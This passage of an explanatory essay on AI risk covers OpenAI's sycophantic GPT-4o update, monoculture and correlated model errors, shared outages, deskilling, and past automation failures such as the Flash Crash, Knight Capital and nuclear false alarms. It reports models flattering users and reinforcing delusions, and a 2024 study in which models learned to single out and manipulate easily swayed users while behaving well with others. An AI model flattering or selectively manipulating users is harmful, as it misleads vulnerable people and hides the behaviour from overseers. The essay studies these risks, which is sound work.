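On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

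The update had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery under control. It also suspected that several other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, had contributed, although each had looked like an improvement when tested alone.

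Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its abilities, checked it for dangerous answers and tried it on a small share of users, who liked it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease. It later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the scores looked good.

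Researchers had already found evidence of this risk. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The closest warning came in November 2024, five months before the update, when Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

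The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had also foreseen the medical danger. In 2023 he asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued, in part, that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might encourage delusional thinking.

The later evidence suggests that he was right to worry, but it does not show how common the harm is:

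- In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people, many of whom would have been ill anyway.
- In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Cases like these can't establish how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.
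- Østergaard and colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose use of chatbots seemed to have done harm, most often by reinforcing delusions. Doctors rarely ask about chatbots, so the records probably miss some cases.
- Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on ordinary people's quarrels. Volunteers who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, and they rated the flattering answers more highly.

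Cheng's experiments are the best evidence that flattery changes what people think, but the harm they measured was mild. The April update can't have caused most of the severe cases, because it was in full use for only a few days. In May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, a Canadian named Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which encouraged his belief that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. The update had strengthened ChatGPT's existing tendency to flatter users, and withdrawing it did not remove that tendency.

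### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5. In 2024 this would have been a routine engineering decision, but some users had become so attached to GPT-4o that they protested publicly. Within days the company restored the old model for paying customers, and it did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, and watching closely for signs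 that they need correcting.

Collingridge's dilemma fits the gases known as CFCs well. The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to develop them in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous chemicals in refrigerators. Nobody had good reason to suspect that they would damage the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry in 1974. The dilemma fits Midgley's other famous invention, leaded petrol, less well. Public health specialists warned in 1925 that its fumes could slowly poison whole cities, yet the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. The flattering update is closer to the case of leaded petrol, where people had a warning while change was still easy and did not act on it.

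The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, applies a related idea to AI. Its 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected. Collingridge worried mainly about acting too late, whereas the evidence dilemma gives equal weight to the harm from acting early and being wrong.

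How much evidence a government should want before it acts depends partly on the cost of waiting. Suppose a rule costs $10 million whether or not the harm it guards against is real. If the harm is real and the government has waited, the damage and late repair cost $50 million. On average, the rule is then worth having if the chance that the harm is real exceeds 20 per cent. If waiting would cost $1 billion, a chance above 1 per cent is enough. Provided that the rule is cheap, it makes sense to demand strong evidence about a harm that people can easily reverse and much less about one that they can't.

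### What can scanning and staged release catch?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of future problems, usually by asking specialists to suggest and rank candidates. For example, the first annual scan of threats to wildlife, which William Sutherland and colleagues published in 2010, listed microplastic pollution when few people were studying it. A scan of AI risks in 2024 could have found flattery and its cause in published papers, but it could hardly have found the date format in the story of the certificates.

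In hindsight, harms seem easier to foresee than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told that a given outcome happened rated it as more likely than people who had not been told this. Østergaard's warning stands out now because it came true, but in 2023 it was one of a great many warnings about chatbots. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because the company had already published guidelines that its models should not be sycophantic.

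Staged release means giving a system to a few people or places first and watching what happens before giving it to more. In 2019 OpenAI released its early model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. This catches harm that is common, quick and unwelcome to users, who then complain. The harm from flattery was none of these. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. Their ratings would barely change the average, and some of them would probably have given the model a thumbs-up. A one-week trial would also miss a delusion that takes three weeks to develop.

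Staged release also protects less when systems are tightly linked. L3Harris had been upgrading the FAA's network one site at a time, and had moved thousands of sites and connections to fibre largely without interrupting service. But each new site joined the same national network, so a fault at any one of them could disrupt the whole of it. Going site by site protects the other sites only if engineers can keep a fault from spreading.

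### Harms that nobody has thought of

AI could almost certainly do harm that nobody has thought of yet, and people who want to slow it down sometimes cite this as a reason. But the same is true of vaccines, bicycles and new tax laws. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing and the regulation itself. A hospital that refuses to use a model that detects sepsis may lose patients the model would have saved, and a bank that delays security fixes to avoid unforeseen outages may be hacked.

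AI may also have unknown benefits, but there are two reasons to doubt that they cancel out the unknown harms. First, a system such as a power grid has been adjusted over decades, and most unplanned changes to something that works make it worse. Second, people can usually still get a delayed benefit later, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Neither reason is decisive, since some patients die waiting for a medical advance.

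In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system and leave no way to recover. They argued that a nuclear reactor would not qualify because even a bad accident stays fairly local. They thought genetically modified crops did qualify, but many biologists disagreed, so the test leaves plenty of room for dispute. Applied to AI, it would be much stricter about an agent that controls a national power grid than about one that transcribes interviews, which seems right.

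Records of past surprises can also make the argument that "we may have missed something" less vague, because they can be used to estimate the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind. The codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method during the Second World War. They divided the number of kinds that had appeared exactly once by the total number of observations. If a register of AI accidents has 200 entries, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 15 per cent. With only two such entries, the chance would be 1 per cent, and the argument would be much weaker.

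The estimate assumes that the next accident happens under the same conditions as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when companies replace their models every few months. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the accidents into kinds, and it doesn't show how bad a new kind would be.

How strong an argument from unknown harm needs to be depends on what it is used to justify. The possibility of such harm is enough reason for a hospital to keep paper forms and practise using them, because the forms are cheap and will help whatever causes the hospital's systems to fail. It is a poor reason on its own to ban the hospital's sepsis model. Anyone who wants a ban should be able to explain why the model is more likely to cause unexpected harm than the overworked staff who would do the job without it.

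## What happens when everyone relies on the same few models?

When many organisations rely on the same model, a single flaw can hit all of them at once, including those that would normally help the others recover. Engineers use the term correlated failure for systems failing together because they share a cause. In the story of the certificates, a small mistake, misreading a date format, did so much damage because hospitals, card processors and grid operators all ran the model that made it.

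### The arithmetic of failing together

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 firms use AI and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures have separate causes, about 100 firms have a failure each year, and more than 150 do in only about one year in a million. If every failure comes from one shared cause, no firm has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all 10,000 have one in the remaining year.

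| Where each firm's 1% risk comes from | Failures in a typical year | Failures in the worst year in 1,000 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own separate causes | About 100 | About 130 | 100 |
| Nine-tenths separate, one-tenth shared | About 90 | 10,000 | About 100 |
| One shared cause | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |

The average is almost the same in every row, so a regulator who looked only at averages would see no difference. The middle row is probably the most realistic, and in it a small shared risk is enough to produce the worst case.

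Shared risk also makes a good record less reassuring, because if the firms share all their risk, they have an 82 per cent chance of going 20 years without a single failure. And if all 10,000 fail together, no firm is left to lend engineers, take in patients or process payments for the others, as 9,900 could if only 100 failed.

### Can a better algorithm leave everyone worse off?

Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", a term borrowed from farming. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the seed shared a genetic trait that happened to make the plants vulnerable.

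*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like the fungus. The paper modelled firms competing for job applicants. In a simpler version with invented figures, two firms want to hire one outstanding applicant. Each firm's own recruiters spot her 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. An algorithm that both firms could buy spots her 80 per cent of the time, but if it misses her for one firm, it misses her for the other too. If both firms make her an offer, she picks one at random. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

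| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both buy it, each firm's chance of hiring her falls from 42 to 40 per cent, and the chance that either of them hires her falls from 84 to 80 per cent. That combined chance is highest, at 92 per cent, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiters. This arrangement doesn't last, because the firm using recruiters would gain by switching.

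*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looked at monoculture from the applicant's side. If ten employers each wrongly reject a tenth of good applicants, and their errors are independent, only one good applicant in 10 billion is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model, that rises to one in ten. In tests on standard datasets, training systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

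Other theorists are less worried. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) argues that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers get more of them and can choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market can lose from monoculture, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. That is plausible for hiring, where a firm that overlooks a good applicant misses out on one employee. But these models don't include systems that break down when everyone makes the same mistake, so they offer little guidance about hospitals or power grids.

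### Do different models make different mistakes?

A hospital could protect itself by having one company's model check another's, provided the two tend to go wrong on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

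On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time, but the models matched 60 per cent of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs, which suggests that models may grow more alike as they improve.

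Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would often choose the same one. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a hospital that relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes can miss the mistakes that both models make.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score CVs, and simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using a mixture of models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the unfairness.

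Newer measurements point the same way, with one exception. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine models that marked the same items. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51, about 5 per cent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

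independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 9 judges and r = 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2. Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models. On a mathematics test, about 5 per cent of the problems were solved by none of them, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one. The protection gained from using a variety of models therefore depends on the subject, and a hospital would have to measure it on its own kind of work.

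In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave 15 open models true and false claims, read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one method, choosing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

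How often two models make the same mistake depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 20 per cent, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent of false claims. Halving p instead, with r still at 0.36, reduces them to 4.2 per cent. A buyer who picks a less accurate model for variety may therefore end up with more shared mistakes.

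### The morning three AI services failed

Using a variety of models also gives less protection if the services go down together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Single outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reported that Grok was down for 3 hours and 37 minutes, the longest confirmed outage of the morning.

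Nobody publicly confirmed a common cause, and the overlap may have been a coincidence. If each service has trouble for 20 hours a month (an invented figure), at random times, all three will have trouble at once for about one hour every five and a half years. At 10 hours a month, it would be one hour every 44 years. Still, the apology to partners suggests that AI services with different names can depend on the same building. A customer who pays for two of them as a precaution may not know this.

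Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that programmers who worked with coding agents could not switch, because all three obvious alternatives were unavailable. The Slovenian magazine Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. The services were back within about four hours, and most of the people affected could wait. But a hospital that lost its sepsis model for a week would need staff who could still recognise sepsis without it.

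### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The best-known evidence that relying on AI might erode people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

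The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the later group included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained, and notes that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking.

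There is another reason for caution about the study. With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. That drop could be due to chance. But trials have usually found that such tools raise detection, so perhaps the patients or the workload had changed, and that change may also explain part of the fall in unaided detection.

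A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the tool and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool and did not get significantly worse afterwards.

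Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could be a loss of attention that wears off once people know they are on their own. The Polish design is more relevant to an outage, which happens while people are still relying on the tool. Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

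Organisations can also lose the ability to work without AI even if their staff stay skilled. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Refusing that support would lead to more deaths. But if a screening programme then employed 44 per cent fewer readers, those who remained could not read every scan during a long outage, however skilled they were.

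### Why insurers are wary

Insurers can lose heavily from correlated failure because their business depends on customers' losses not all happening at once. Suppose each of the 10,000 firms buys insurance, each failure costs $1 million, and claims average $100 million a year. A premium of about $10,000 per firm would cover the average claims. The insurer needs $150 million to pay the claims in practically every year if failures are independent, but $10 billion if a shared cause makes all the firms fail at once.

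In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

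This is good evidence that insurers take correlated failure seriously, but not that a disaster is likely. Insurers also exclude war and nuclear accidents, which are rare, because the losses would be too large and too closely linked. Some of the new exclusions are probably aimed at ordinary lawsuits over copyright or defamation. Other insurers see a business opportunity. Munich Re has insured companies against poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

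### Separate agents are not always safer

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that giving everyone a separate system can make ordinary performance worse. They compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent, in four simulated settings where people had to share something scarce.

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
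|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of code merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with urgent facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

These figures are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another. In the remaining setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

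The agents failed in different ways. When they shared a computing budget, the proportion that ever acted fell as the team grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, an agent often had all the facts about an urgent patient but did not book the appointment. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading the other agents' messages.

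*Worse Together* has limited bearing on monoculture because it tested dividing control among agents that ran on the same model within each team, rather than mixing models. It also measured everyday performance, not what happens when the single agent breaks down, which would affect every user at once. The gap between the teams and the single agent could also change. With clearer instructions about urgent bookings, the clinic teams using Opus 5 rose to 95 per cent across all the clinic scenarios, while the single agent scored 84 per cent without those instructions.

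When AI agents fail because they all make the same choice, as when trading programs all sell together, even a trivial difference between them can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread themselves across shared resources to finish eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25 finished jobs with each of two models, from 6.0 with one and 5.0 with the other. Giving all nine the same number helped far less with one model and made results worse with the other.

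### Can developers fix a shared model once for everyone?

When someone finds a flaw in a shared model, the developer can correct it for every customer at once, an advantage that warnings about monoculture tend to leave out. If 10,000 firms each used a different system, each would have to find and repair its own faults, and most would have far less money for testing than a frontier developer. OpenAI's flattering update reached a huge number of people, but the company withdrew it from all of them within days.

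A central fix helps much less if the affected systems can't receive it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In the certificate story, withdrawing the new version would stop further revocations but would not restore the certificates it had already revoked. Developers also can't withdraw a model that customers have downloaded and run on their own machines.

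Whether sharing a model is worth the risk depends on how much worse it is for everyone to fail together. Suppose that 10,000 firms with separate models each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they all switch to one model, better testing and quicker fixes halve that chance to 0.5 per cent, but any failure hits all of them at once. The average falls from 100 failures a year to 50, so the shared model is better unless 10,000 failures on one day do more than twice as much harm as 10,000 spread over a century. They probably wouldn't if the firms use AI to screen CVs. They easily could in hospitals, because a hospital whose systems are down can normally send its emergency patients to the next one, but not if that hospital's systems are down too.

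## Could automated systems crash a market or start a war?

Automated systems crashed a market for about half an hour in May 2010. None has started a war, but computers have given false warnings of nuclear attack several times, and each time people realised the mistake before anyone launched a missile. The danger in both settings is that machines act, or require people to act, faster than anyone can check whether the machines are right, a problem Perrow would have called tight coupling.

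### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program set the rate of selling at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

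*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report on what happened next. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another, and the extra trading made the program sell faster.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. Each minute's volume is then B plus 0.09 × k times the previous minute's volume. If k is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If k is 10, it settles at 10 times B, and the program sells more than five times as fast as when k is 5. If k is above about 11, volume and selling keep growing until buyers run out.

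The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because there were few buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index had been down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at about $1 trillion.

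The official report, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the regulator of futures markets, mainly blamed the large sale in a market that was already short of buyers. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini trading. But the sale went in one direction, while much of the other trading was firms passing the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other middlemen together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed such a large sale.

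Researchers still disagree about the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. Kirilenko and others concluded in an early draft that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices swing more. In the published version, they emphasise that high-frequency traders traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Other researchers point to a breakdown in the usual link between the prices of E-minis and shares, or to signs of trouble hours earlier. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, had also been placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His orders may have weakened the market, but how much they contributed to the crash is disputed.

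Apart from Sarao's orders, most of the programs did roughly what their owners wanted. Nancy Leveson is interested in similar accidents, in which nothing fails. Much smaller events of this kind were common. Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and 2011, each over in less than 1.5 seconds. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) discusses the same set of events.

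### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake on one computer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers had later moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused an order setting, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

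When the market opened, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. After the faulty trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers as well. Knight had no automatic control that stopped trading when its losses or positions grew too large.

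Enforcing an existing limit would have prevented most of the damage. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The SEC also noted that Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could make similar errors.

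### What has AI changed in finance?

The programs in these two cases followed rules that people had written. Many trading firms now also use machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in past data. They also use language models to read news and company reports. Lenders use machine learning to estimate who will repay a loan. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of financial firms said they used AI, and 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used. Only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, but AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

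In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England warned that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also considered the possibility that a trading model that makes more money when markets are in trouble might learn to act in ways that make trouble more likely. In lending, the Bank worried that a weakness in widely used models could lead many banks to misjudge the same risks.

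There is limited evidence that AI traders herd. The International Monetary Fund found in October 2024 that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020, which could mean that they sold together. However, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve ran language models through a trading experiment previously done with people. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than the people had, though different instructions could make them herd.

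That experiment is mildly reassuring about copying, but models that have learned the same pattern can make the same choice without copying one another. To anticipate this, regulators would need to know which firms use which models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

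Lending is probably a more serious long-term risk than trading. A half-hour fall in share prices does little lasting damage, and an exchange can stop it by halting trading. But if many banks use a faulty model to approve mortgages for three years, a trading halt won't help the borrowers who can't repay. Something similar happened in the 2008 crisis, when banks and rating agencies relied on models that underestimated how many American mortgages could default at the same time.

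Borrowing to fund AI is a separate risk that would exist even if no bank used AI. According to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area could spread to others. If AI companies earn less than investors expect, lenders could lose money even if the technology never malfunctions.

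### How could a false warning start a war?

A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps ten minutes. A leader who waits for proof of an attack may lose some of the weapons needed to answer it, which creates pressure to launch on a warning alone. Even if a leader responds to a faulty sensor only by putting forces on alert, this may alarm the other side, which can see bombers moving and submarines leaving port but can't see that a faulty sensor was the cause.

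Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. Petrov reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that engineers had rushed the system into service. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles a few minutes later, found nothing. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

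Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed on the warning, so nobody knows how close the incident came to war. But the warning came at a bad time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet commanders had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane.

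The timing of a warning matters because people judge it partly by what they already expect. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, an alarm is about 1 per cent likely to be real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. Leaders who wrongly believe an attack is that likely will have good reason, given that belief, to trust a false alarm.

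AI could reduce or increase the danger from false alarms. A model that compares many kinds of sensor data might recognise a reflection like the one that confused the Soviet satellites. But a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite is also the kind of unfamiliar case on which models fail unpredictably. Slovic and Lin (2026) worry more about the people who receive the information. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* argues that AI could speed up escalation, worsen human errors of judgement and give leaders more information than they can take in during a crisis.

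### Do people question the machine?

Petrov doubted his computer, but people often don't doubt theirs. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch the instruments in a simple flight simulator. The researchers gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right and told them that the instruments were always right.

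When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. Students in a simulator have less at stake than an officer at a warning centre, but a related study found similar mistakes among airline pilots.

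Soldiers have also trusted a machine that was wrong. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. People were, at least formally, in control of that launch, so a rule that a person must approve every attack offers much less protection if that person has a minute to decide and no independent way to check.

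### What do language models do in wargames?

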